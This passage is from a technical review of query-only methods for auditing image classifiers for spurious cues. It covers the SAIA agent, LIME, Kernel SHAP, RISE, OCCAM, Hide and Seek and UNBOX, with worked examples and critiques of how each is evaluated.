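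In the OR model, an agent that has found only "wooden" gets no such sign that an attribute is missing. Every wooden bench scores high, and a metal bench scores low unless it is on a beach. If one of the ten metal benches is on a beach, the predictiveness score is still 0.95, so the agent stops after finding only one of the two attributes. Li and colleagues suggest this early stopping as the explanation.

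It can explain only one of SAIA's four failures, however, because in the other three the agent found neither attribute. This is probably because changing one attribute at a time doesn't work in an OR model. If the agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach and changes only the wood to metal, or only the beach to a street, the score stays high and each attribute seems irrelevant. The score drops only when the agent changes both at once.

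Ordinary pictures make this worse because many have at least one of the attributes. One OR model responds to buses that are red or in a city, and most buses are in a city, so the agent gets few low scores to learn from. SAIA concluded that the bench model gave higher scores to traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, and such benches are often wooden.

Li and colleagues propose a tree-structured series of experiments that would require the agent to look for further attributes. An auditor can do something similar by hand. After finding "wooden", the auditor runs the agent again with only pictures of metal benches, so that the beach is the only attribute that can raise the score. If the first run finds nothing, the auditor can start from low-scoring pictures and add one attribute at a time, since either attribute alone raises the score in an OR model.

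### The agent's expectations

SAIA did worse on the models with reversed stereotypes than on those with familiar ones, although its scores still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's prior beliefs limit which hypotheses it considers. An agent that has learned to associate ties with men from its training data may test "man" early and "woman" late or never.

The image generator adds its own bias. When Li and colleagues prompted it for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always produced an image of a man. If a tie detector gave higher scores to ties worn by women, nearly all of these images would score low, and the agent would have no high score to explain unless it prompted for a woman. Top-scoring photographs could reveal the pattern immediately by showing women in ties, so the lack of photographs is probably the biggest handicap when an auditor is looking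 for cues they don't expect.

The agent also works more slowly when its test pictures share the classifier's bias. Li and colleagues took a detector that scores ties higher when men wear them, and replaced "a person" in the agent's prompts with "a man" in a chosen share of cases and "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the detector's reliance on gender at every share they tried, including 0% and 100%, but needed more rounds when the pictures mostly showed men. If every picture shows a man, every score is high, and the agent can't tell why from the scores alone.

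The instructions also steer the agent by listing types of bias to look for, including settings, race, gender, age, lighting and camera angle. Their examples are a dog classifier that gives higher scores to white dogs and a surfboard classifier that gives higher scores to beach scenes. White objects and beach settings are both among the 18 planted kinds of bias. The benchmark therefore mostly tests the agent on types of cue that its instructions mention, and an unlisted type, such as a photographer's watermark, might be harder to find.

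The agent's expectations can also affect how it interprets its results. MAIA can therefore use a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the pictures. SAIA has a similar tool that works without access to the current hypotheses. An auditor can reduce the bias further by requiring the agent to test the opposite of every hypothesis, such as testing women in ties whenever it tests men in ties.

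### Teachers in classrooms and pedestrians on crosswalks

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8, two widely used models in which they had planted nothing. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between a picture and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". YOLOv8 is an object detector, and they used a version for autonomous driving. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognize scientists, and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours bikers seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

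They then selected real photographs with and without each attribute and compared the average scores.

| Model and object | Generated images, with / without the attribute | Real images, with / without the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
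| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go in the same direction in real photographs as in generated ones, which Li and colleagues regard as strong support. The sizes match less closely. The difference shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses, but doubles from 0.21 to 0.42 for pedestrians.

Small differences in CLIP's similarities can still change its output probabilities substantially. CLIP classifiers normally multiply the similarities by about 100 before the softmax. An increase of 0.02 for "teacher" then multiplies its probability relative to another label by about 7, if the other label's similarity stays the same. But a classroom probably also raises the similarity for "student" or "classroom", so the effect on the final probability could be much smaller.

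The teacher result may also be harmless, because a photograph of a woman in a park gives no sign that she is a teacher, so a person would rely on the classroom too. Relying on a crosswalk to recognize pedestrians is more of a concern, because people also cross roads where there is none. But the real photographs with and without crosswalks differ in other ways. Pedestrians away from crosswalks may be smaller in the picture or partly hidden, and the poster describes the same reliance as one on people walking in side view at urban crossings. An auditor could isolate the crosswalk's effect by editing it out of a photograph and leaving the pedestrian unchanged.

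### Agents since SAIA

Most of the agents that followed in 2026 explain a network's internals, so an auditor with only an API can't use them directly. *AnyBottle* (2026) works on activations. It labels visual concepts with a compact version of MAIA that runs on local models and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies the cycle of hypothesis, test and revision to features inside language models.

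*From Input to Output* (2026) does the same, but its agent also stores successful revisions and reuses them when it explains later features. This could help an auditor with 1,000 classes. An agent that has found that the classifier relies on water for "snorkel" could test water early for "scuba diver". The stored revisions might also strengthen the agent's expectations.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) is closer to SAIA in purpose, since it searches for unexpected associations in models that combine images and text. It gets candidate associations from image captions and a language model, and doesn't use an agent to design experiments.

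Agents built on newer language models still have difficulty establishing causes. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents searched a language model for the internal feature that represents a given concept. They designed good contrasts, such as Portuguese against Spanish, to separate the right feature from similar ones. But the features they chose scored 31.5 on a test of whether changing a feature changes the model's output as intended, compared with 57.8 for features chosen by experts. These agents had access to activations, so the result is only indirect evidence about audits that use queries alone.

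Anthropic has replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times since Li and colleagues used it, and a current model might do considerably better on their 130 planted reliances. A fair rerun would need new pairs of objects and attributes, because their appendix lists all the original pairs and a newer model may have seen them during training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) identifies such memorization as one of the problems in tests of these agents.

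## Using real images when some are available

An auditor who has a few dozen photographs of snorkels doesn't have to search for a picture that the classifier recognizes. The class probability is usually high from the first query, so cut-offs and rounding hide less than they would early in an UNBOX search. Photographs also contain things that nobody would think to put in a prompt, such as a watermark in the corner, and they don't have an image generator's biases.

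The auditor still doesn't need gradients or activations. The basic experiment is to hide part of a photograph, query the classifier again and measure how far the class probability falls.

### Hiding four regions by hand

Suppose a photograph has four regions: a snorkel, water, a face and sky. The auditor can cover any combination of them in grey, which gives 2^4 = 16 pictures. Suppose also that the classifier's probability for "snorkel" depends only on whether the snorkel and the water are visible.

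| Snorkel | Water | Snorkel probability |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.50 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.30 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.10 |

Hiding one region at a time takes five queries, including one for the original image. Hiding the snorkel lowers the probability by 0.60, and hiding the water lowers it by 0.40. These drops add up to 1.00, but hiding both regions together lowers the probability by only 0.80, because each region matters more when the other is visible.

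Hiding one region at a time fails completely when either of two regions is enough for the classification, just as changing one attribute at a time failed on the OR bench detector. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE therefore hide regions in many combinations.

### LIME fits a formula to the altered pictures

LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It uses the Quick-Shift algorithm by default, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). LIME can only assign importance to whole patches, so if one patch contains both the snorkel and some water, the auditor can't tell which of them influenced the classifier.

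The program then hides random sets of patches, queries the classifier with each altered picture, and fits a formula that predicts the class probability from the visible patches:

g(z) = w(0) + w(1)·z(1) + … + w(M)·z(M)

Here M is the number of patches, z(i) is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight w(i) is the patch's contribution. The program chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

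Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The sum runs over the altered pictures, and f(z) is the class probability the classifier returned. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a picture's distance from the original, gives more distant pictures less influence, and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. To keep the explanation short, the program selects a limited number of patches before calculating the final weights. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for the Inception classifier.

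If all 16 pictures in the snorkel example count equally, the best additive formula is 0.05 + 0.50 × snorkel + 0.30 × water, with zero weight for the face and the sky. It is off by 0.05 on every picture, predicting 0.85 instead of 0.90 for the full photograph, because a sum can't account for the snorkel and the water reinforcing each other. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the auditor can measure this error and report it with the explanation. If pictures close to the original count for more, the two weights move towards the one-at-a-time drops of 0.60 and 0.40.

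*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) lists LIME's default image settings as 50 patches and 1,000 altered pictures. At ten queries a second, explaining one photograph takes 100 seconds.

### Kernel SHAP changes the weighting

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of formula but replaces LIME's π(z) with one derived from game theory. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of contributions meets three conditions:

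- The contributions and the constant add up to the model's output.
- A feature that was missing from the start gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution doesn't fall.

The solution is the Shapley value. To calculate it by hand, the auditor starts with everything hidden, reveals the regions in every possible order, and averages the rise in probability from each region. Revealing the snorkel raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50 in the half of the orders where it comes before the water, and from 0.30 to 0.90 in the other half. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.40 and 0.60, which is 0.50. The water gets 0.30, and the two add up to the full difference of 0.80. If either region alone were enough for 0.90, each would get 0.40, whereas hiding one region at a time would give each zero.

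A photograph with 50 patches has about 10^15 combinations, so the program queries a sample and fits the formula with this weighting:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

Here k is the number of visible patches and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k patches out of M. With four patches, a picture with one or three visible gets a weight of 0.25, and a picture with two visible gets 0.125. The weight is infinite when all or none of the patches are visible, which forces the formula to match the classifier exactly on those two pictures.

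LIME gives the most weight to pictures close to the original, while Kernel SHAP gives pictures with nearly everything hidden as much weight as those close to the original. Rawal and colleagues, who worked mostly with text and tables, report defaults of 500 queries per prediction for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME.

### RISE averages random masks

RISE needs no patches. The program draws a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, makes each cell visible or hidden with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the photograph by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and queries the classifier. The importance of a pixel λ is the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible:

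S(λ) ≈ [1 / (E[M] × N)] × Σ f(I ⊙ M(i)) × M(i, λ)

N is the number of masks, I ⊙ M(i) is the photograph under mask i, M(i, λ) is that mask's value at pixel λ, and E[M] is the average mask value, one half.

In the snorkel example, the snorkel is visible in eight of the 16 pictures. Four of these have a probability of 0.90 and four have 0.50, so the snorkel's importance is 5.6 / 8 = 0.70. The face and the sky have no effect but still get 0.45, the average over all pictures, so only the differences between pixels in a RISE map are meaningful.

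| | One at a time | LIME, equal influence | Kernel SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Water | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Face | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Queries per photograph in published settings | One per region, plus one | 1,000 | 500 | 4,000 to 8,000 |

Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks on a network called VGG16 and 8,000 on ResNet-50, which would take 7 and 13 minutes at ten queries a second. They compared maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring the area under the falling probability curve, where a smaller area is better. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and LIME 0.122, but RISE used eight times as many queries as LIME, which had 1,000.

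*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) trains a second network to produce the map directly, which is much faster. The training requires gradients through the classifier, so an auditor with only API access can't use this approach.

### What masked pictures do to the scores

A photograph with half of its patches in grey looks like nothing in the classifier's training data. Its class probability therefore reflects both the loss of the hidden object and the classifier's response to grey patches. The softmax probabilities for an entirely grey picture still add up to 1, so some classes have to score above average. If the grey picture in the example had a snorkel probability of 0.40 instead of 0.10, the Shapley values for the same photograph would add up to 0.50 instead of 0.80.

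The edge of a mask can also create evidence for a class that isn't in the photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background "balloon". Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often recognize what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* proposes LIME-G, a version of LIME that uses a generative model to fill hidden regions with realistic content. But a generator that continues the surroundings may replace hidden water with more water, which removes no evidence from the image. An auditor can repeat the test with grey, blur and generated content, and trust a region's measured importance only if all three results agree.

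A company could also exploit the difference between masked and ordinary inputs. Rawal and colleagues reproduced a known attack that does this on loan and criminal justice models, which use tabular data rather than images. Each model based its real decisions on a sensitive feature such as race or gender, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. In nine of ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first at most 5% of the time.

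### A heat map has no words in it

LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE each produce a heat map that marks the important parts of one photograph. A map that highlights the water would look the same whether the classifier was responding to water, the colour blue, the texture of waves or a bright area at the bottom of the picture.

In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet-50 reports both sheep and a cow in a picture of several sheep, one of them black. The RISE maps link the white sheep to "sheep" and the black one to "cow". The researchers suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. That is a reasonable guess, but the map only locates the animal. Testing whether its colour matters requires recolouring it and querying the model again.

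Some cues have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding patches can't reveal this rule because every patch has the same tint.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also proves a limit on what an auditor can conclude from the numbers in a heat map. The result covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, the contributions for that model are the sums of the contributions for the other two. If the set of possible models is rich enough, as it easily is with neural networks, then in the worst case these contributions are no better than random guessing for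 working out how the output responds to changes in a feature.

Suppose two classifiers respond only to how blue a picture is. Both give a particular picture a probability of 0.6 and the comparison pictures an average of 0.4, so a complete method must assign blueness a contribution of +0.2 in both. But as the picture gets bluer, the first classifier's probability may keep rising while the second's, already past its peak, falls. Querying each classifier once more with a bluer picture would reveal this difference, which the contribution doesn't show.

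The theorem doesn't cover LIME or RISE, whose numbers needn't add up in this way but may still be unreliable. It also doesn't imply that SHAP fails on every network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then evaluating the model directly on inputs that answer it. To find out whether removing the water lowers the snorkel probability, for example, the auditor can remove the water and compare the probabilities.

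### OCCAM removes things it can name

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026), a method from researchers who include one of the lead authors of UNBOX, replaces anonymous patches with named things:

1. Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, lists the concepts it finds in a photograph, such as "beak" or "feathers".
2. SAM 3, a segmentation model, outlines the region that matches each concept. The program discards a concept if SAM 3 can't find it.
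3. LaMa, an inpainting model, erases one region at a time and fills the hole to match the surroundings.
4. The classifier scores each edited photograph, and the program records the change in the probability of the class it originally predicted.

If s is the original probability and s(i) the probability without concept i, the percentage drop is:

drop = 100 × max(0, s − s(i)) / s

A fall from 0.80 to 0.20 is a drop of 100 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%, and so is a fall from 0.08 to 0.02. If the probability rises, the formula gives zero, so random ups and downs don't cancel out. A concept whose removal raises the probability by 10% in half of the photographs and lowers it by 10% in the other half gets an average drop of 5%. When looking for weak cues, an auditor should instead average the plain difference s − s(i), which OCCAM also stores.

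A photograph with five concepts takes six queries to the classifier, so fifty such photographs take 300 queries, or half a minute at ten queries a second. At the same rate, RISE would take 11 hours with 8,000 masks per photograph. The other models run on the auditor's own machine.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that finds concept regions using activations and gradients. They removed each method's regions in the same way from 15,380 photographs in Broden, a dataset with outlines of objects and parts.

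| Classifier | Average drop, OCCAM / CE-FAM | Largest drop per photograph, OCCAM / CE-FAM | Largest change in log-odds, OCCAM / CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.2% / 44.2% | 93.9% / 84.1% | 4.57 / 3.37 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.8% / 49.1% | 95.9% / 87.8% | 6.56 / 4.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% / 46.2% | 96.2% / 87.0% | 6.76 / 5.08 |

The log-odds of a class are log[P / (1 − P)], which compares its probability P with the combined probability of all other classes. The fall from 0.80 to 0.20 lowers the log-odds by 2.77.

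OCCAM's average drop is about three percentage points larger than CE-FAM's. It leads by more on the largest drop, but a method that tries more regions per photograph has more chances of a large drop, and Russo and colleagues don't give the number of regions for either method. OCCAM's clearest advantage is coverage. It found usable regions in 99.6% of the photographs, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

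### Does the concept matter, or the size of the hole?

Erasing a large part of almost any photograph lowers the class probability. To show that a concept matters, the auditor has to compare the effect of removing it with that of removing a random region of the same size. The experiments Russo and colleagues describe include no such control. They exclude only regions that cover at least 99% of the photograph, so a concept could occupy 90% of the photograph and still count.

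Their example of a finished explanation shows the problem. For the class "macaw", the report lists very large average drops for "parrot", "avian", "tropical_bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and very small ones for "beak" and "eye". It suggests that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on the shape of the beak or eye. But any competent classifier would show much the same drops. The first five words probably led SAM 3 to outline most or all of the bird, and a picture without the bird should get a low probability for "macaw". The beak and eye are small, and the rest of the macaw remains visible when either one is removed.

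Russo and colleagues checked for inpainting artefacts with FID, which measures how much the overall statistics of two image collections differ. They got 0.76 for Broden and 1.20 for ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, and conclude that the drops come from removing the concepts. But because FID compares whole collections, it can miss traces of inpainting that a classifier reacts to in individual images. It also doesn't separate the effect of a concept from that of its size.

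An auditor can add the missing control by moving each outline to another part of the same photograph, erasing that region and subtracting the resulting drop from the concept's drop. This nearly doubles the number of queries. The control works for a beak or a patch of water, but not for an object that fills most of the picture, because any region of the same size would overlap it.

Russo and colleagues also tested models that match images to class names. They ranked concepts by importance relative to size, took the top three, and erased them cumulatively, starting with the weakest. The accuracy of one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, fell from 0.69 to 0.23, 0.11 and 0.07. SigLIP, a similar model, fell from 0.78 to 0.29, 0.17 and 0.14. Unlike the ranking, these accuracy figures aren't adjusted for size, and there are none for erasing random regions. Wrong answers should be expected when the erased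 concept is the object that defines the class. Concepts outside the class are more informative, such as hair, smiling faces and "youth" for "volleyball".

Erasing one concept at a time also misses cues when either of two is enough for the prediction, so an auditor with queries left should erase the main concepts in pairs as well.

### OCCAM's other two tests

In a separate experiment, Russo and colleagues checked whether OCCAM's outlines match the true positions of objects in ImageNet-S. To make the outlines comparable with other methods' maps, they multiplied them by maps from Grad-CAM, which uses activations and gradients. They say that OCCAM itself doesn't need Grad-CAM, but an auditor with only an API couldn't reproduce these scores.

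The scores also provide little information about the classifiers. OCCAM located the object in 68% of cases for both ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, and its two other location scores were identical for both. This suggests that the result depends mainly on the segmentation model. CE-FAM did better than OCCAM, scoring 74% against 68% on ResNet-50 and 78% against 66% on ViT-B/16.

The program turns local explanations into a global one by storing every photograph, concept and probability change in a linked database, which Russo and colleagues call an ontology. A language model queries the database and writes a report on a class. For five classes, 30 people rated these reports 4.70 out of 5 on average, slightly higher than the 4.55 for reports that a language model wrote from a plain-text summary of the same results. The raters judged whether the reports fitted a set of images, which is a weaker test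 than checking whether the reports predict the classifier's behaviour on new images.

### Hide and Seek starts from a list of concepts

OCCAM starts with a photograph and finds concepts in it. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, start with a list of concepts from the user and find photographs that show them. For the concept "smiling", the program works as follows:

1. SigLIP converts the phrase and every photograph in a collection into lists of numbers, and the program selects the 50 photographs that match best.
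2. The program divides each photograph into square patches and selects those that match "smiling" unusually well, about 7% of them.
3. It hides these patches in up to seven ways, including blur, black, white, noise and reversed colours, and keeps the version in which SigLIP's numbers have moved most directly away from "smiling".
4. It subtracts the class probability of the hidden version from that of the original, giving a local score for each photograph.
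5. It averages the local scores and divides by their standard deviation.

This takes 100 queries per concept, or ten seconds at ten queries a second. The last step divides the average drop by the standard deviation, so a concept with an average drop of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 2, while one with 0.30 for both scores 1. The division is meant to lower the scores of concepts that SigLIP located badly, but it also lowers the score of a strong cue that matters only in some settings.

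When a classifier has many classes, the choice of photographs can cause problems. The 50 best matches for "water" in a general collection will mostly show lakes and seas, for which the snorkel probability is already near zero and can't fall much. An auditor should first narrow the collection to photographs the classifier labels "snorkel".

Tokas and colleagues compared Hide and Seek with TCAV, the concept-vector method that needs activations and gradients, and with PCBM, which trains a substitute model to predict the classifier's output from concepts. They made the reference ranking by blacking out each concept's region and averaging the fall in probability over 100 photographs. They used CelebA (celebrity faces), with 26 concepts and the classes "male" and "attractive", and COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes), with 103 concepts and 20 classes. The table shows each method's rank correlation with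 the reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | CelebA: ResNet-18 | CelebA: ViT | CelebA: ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff: ResNet-18 | COCO-Stuff: ViT | COCO-Stuff: ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.257 |
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.163 | 0.211 | 0.214 |

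Hide and Seek comes first in every column, but the reference ranking also comes from hiding regions, which gives Hide and Seek an advantage. Even so, its correlations on everyday scenes are only about 0.3. TCAV measures how the output responds to a shift in the activations, so it could measure this accurately and still give a different ranking from the reference.

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and ran a second test without it. They added a coloured block, one colour per class, to a share of the training pictures and trained a classifier at each of 11 levels from 0% to 100%. A classifier that relies more on the block should rely less on the real concepts. Hide and Seek's average score for the real concepts followed this decline, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. This is better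 evidence, but it tests whether the scores fall overall, not whether the method ranks individual concepts correctly.

The most useful result for an auditor without the company's data is that photographs from other collections can still give a higher correlation than TCAV. When Tokas and colleagues took the faces from other collections, the correlation for ResNet-18 on CelebA fell from 0.615 to 0.571 with one and to 0.463 with another, compared with 0.319 for TCAV. The second collection's pictures were cropped so tightly that they often left out hair and necklaces.

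The researchers also applied the method to ten models that write captions, including GPT-4o. For each model, they listed the 20 objects out of 79 that pushed it most towards male words and the 20 that pushed it most towards female words. Neckties were on the male list for nine of the ten models. Several other objects were on the male or female list for only six models. If the lists were random, one or two objects would be on the male list for six or more models, and one or two on the female list, so these weaker results need to be replicated.

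Hide and Seek can't test lighting, mood or anything else without a location, and the user has to think of the concept in advance. An auditor could take candidate words from OCCAM and then test them with Hide and Seek on other photographs.

### Summarizing many predictions

After explaining hundreds of photographs, the auditor has to combine the results. Rule of Thumb, Rawal and colleagues' method for recorded answers, saves time by fitting a single model for all of them. On a legal text classifier, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each further one took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per prediction. In the test with hidden sensitive features, Rule of Thumb ranked the right feature first more than 89% of the time, because it uses no artificial inputs that a company could treat differently from real ones.

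*GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) lets a user ask questions such as "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" about a database of local explanations. A language model translates the question into SQL, a standard database language, and a second model turns the result into a sentence. With Gemma 2 9B as the translator, 95.2% of 500 test questions returned the correct result, though these questions came from the same 24 templates as the training questions.

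On 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or structure, 99.3% of the queries ran without an error, but only 35.0% of the results were correct. A user who asks an unusual question will therefore often get a fluent answer to a different question, so an auditor should read the SQL before relying on the answer. Even when the SQL is correct, the stored explanations may be wrong. If they came from an analysis that confused a concept with the size of its region, GLARE would report the same mistake as a percentage.

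## Checking whether a description is true of the classifier

Each of these searches can produce a description, such as "water" for the class "snorkel", but the auditor must still check whether it is true of the classifier. Researchers judge descriptions by how well they match the class name, how well they match the training images, or how well they predict the classifier's scores on new images. Only the third standard tests an explanation, because an explanation is a rule about how the classifier responds.

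The standards can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a snorkel classifier has learned to respond mainly to blue water.

| Description | Resembles the class name? | Common in the training images? | Does adding it raise the snorkel probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Water | No | Yes | Strongly |
| Sky | No | Yes | No |
| Blue wall | No | No | Yes |

This classifier responds far more to water than to a breathing tube, but someone judging descriptions by the class name would rate "breathing tube" the best and "water" a failure. The classifier also ignores the sky and responds to the blue wall, but someone judging by the training images would count "sky" as a success and "blue wall" as a failure.

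### UNBOX's three tests

Carnemolla and colleagues evaluated UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes, 15 with known spurious cues and 15 without. They joined the five words UNBOX found for each class into one text and compared it with the same three things as in the ablation:

- **The class name.** A text encoder called T5-XL converts both texts into lists of numbers, and the program compares the lists.
- **Keywords from training images.** LLaVA writes captions for 100 training images of the class, and the program keeps the five most frequent informative words. It then compares the two sets of words in the same way.
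- **Validation images.** The five words serve as a label for the class, and the program checks how well this label fits ImageNet's validation images of the class.

They ran the same tests on three other methods. CLIP-Dissect and WWW label neurons using activations and images. *DEXTER*, the earlier prompt search by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), needs the classifier's weights. Each cell gives the ResNet-50 result first and the ViT-B/16 result second.

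| Words from | Match with class name | Match with training keywords | Match with validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 ± 0.09 / 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.04 / 0.45 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.04 / 0.43 ± 0.04 |
| Random words | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
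| Training keywords | – | – | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| True class names | – | – | 0.90 / 0.90 |

In the first two tests, UNBOX did best on ViT-B/16 and came second to CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, which is a good result for a method that uses only queries. It did less well on the validation images, where it was 10 points behind WWW on ResNet-50 and 20 behind on ViT-B/16. Carnemolla and colleagues describe the 10-point gap as nearly closed and, for ViT-B/16, mention only UNBOX's lead over CLIP-Dissect.

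CLIP-Dissect and WWW have an advantage in the third test because they chose their words using the same validation images that the test uses. But they may be at a disadvantage overall, because only one of their five words describes the class output. The other four describe neurons in the layer before it, which may respond to parts or textures that several classes share. A fairer test would also score the class-output word alone.

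### What the numbers measure

The results for all 30 classes support the earlier suspicion that the first two measures give the share of classes matched correctly. Random words score 0.03 in every test, which is about the 1/30 chance of guessing the right class.

The other scores provide a stronger check. CLIP-Dissect and WWW return the same words on every run, so if their scores are shares of 30 classes, each must be a multiple of 1/30. All eight of their scores in the first two tests are such multiples, rounded to two decimals. For example, 0.77 is 23/30, 0.73 is 22/30 and 0.43 is 13/30. Only 31 of the 101 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 1.00 are rounded multiples of 1/30, so if all values were equally likely, eight scores would all fit about one time in 13,000.

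The validation scores don't follow the pattern, since no multiple of 1/30 rounds to 0.85 or 0.76. They could still be fractions of individual images, and ImageNet has 50 of those per class.

If the scores are accuracies, UNBOX's 0.64 means it matched about 19 of the 30 class names. A match then requires only that the five words be closer to the right name than to the other 29, so a description made up entirely of spurious cues can count as a match. For example, "water, waves, fish, reef, boat" could be correct for "snorkel" if no other class in the set relates to the sea.

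With so few classes, small differences between methods are also weak evidence that one is better. The ± 0.09 next to UNBOX's 0.64 is the spread between three runs on the same 30 classes. The choice of classes adds a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 30), which is also about 0.09. CLIP-Dissect's lead of 0.13 on ResNet-50 is about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, and UNBOX's lead of 0.22 over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16 is about 1.8 times. A class-by-class comparison could be more precise because every method had the same classes, but it can't be done from the published averages.

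None of the three tests, as described, queries the classifier, and this is their main limitation. The true class names score 0.90 for both networks and the training keywords 0.76 for both, which makes sense if the scoring doesn't involve the network. The classifier affects a method's result only through the words the method found. The tests can show that the words suit the class, but not that the classifier responds to what the words name.

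### When a low score counts as a discovery

Carnemolla and colleagues argue that a description that poorly matches the class name may reveal a real bias in the classifier. In their example, ViT-B/16's output for the class "space bar" responds to scenes of typing, whether or not the space bar is visible. The description "typing at a keyboard" would then be true of the classifier even though it differs from the class name.

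This argument is reasonable for a single class, but it prevents the measure from counting against UNBOX, because a good match shows that the method recovered the class and a poor match may show that it uncovered a bias. The same argument would excuse CLIP-Dissect's 0.27 on ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect matched 23 classes and UNBOX about 19. UNBOX may have found biases that CLIP-Dissect missed, or it may have failed on more classes.

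*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* warns that when a test compares an agent's explanation with an existing one, the existing one may be subjective or incomplete. A class name is also an incomplete reference for what a classifier has learned.

If poor matches mostly reflect bias in the classifier, they should be concentrated in the 15 classes with known spurious cues. The existing experiment could test this, but Carnemolla and colleagues report only averages over all 30 classes. The auditor can settle individual cases with queries. For "space bar", the auditor would compare the class's probability on pictures of people typing with the space bar out of view and on matching pictures of the same people writing by hand. If typing raises the probability, the description has revealed a real bias even though it doesn't match the class name; otherwise, the description is wrong.

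### A description can fit the picture and miss the cause

Many other evaluations measure how well a text fits an image. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, point out that a description of anything visible scores well on such measures. In their example, two existing methods produced phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground" for a picture of a brambling, a small bird. Both phrases fit the picture, but they would also fit many other birds. Their method, FaithTrace, returned "orange mottled plumage", which is distinctive of bramblings.

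FaithTrace connects each text to a direction in the classifier's internal features and measures whether a small step in that direction raises the raw class score. On ResNet-50, the step lowered the score in 86% of cases for random texts, 39% for the top text from the similarity-based method Text-To-Concept, 25% for an earlier method by the same researchers, and 4% for FaithTrace. FaithTrace's low figure is expected because it chooses its texts by this same measure. The results for Text-To-Concept and the earlier method are more informative because they show that a text can fit a picture even when a step in its direction lowers the class score.

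Without gradients and activations, an auditor can still check a description by changing the image and querying the classifier again. Yamauchi and colleagues note that hiding a region can't show whether the classifier responds to a snake's body or to its scaly texture, but that giving the snake smooth skin would.

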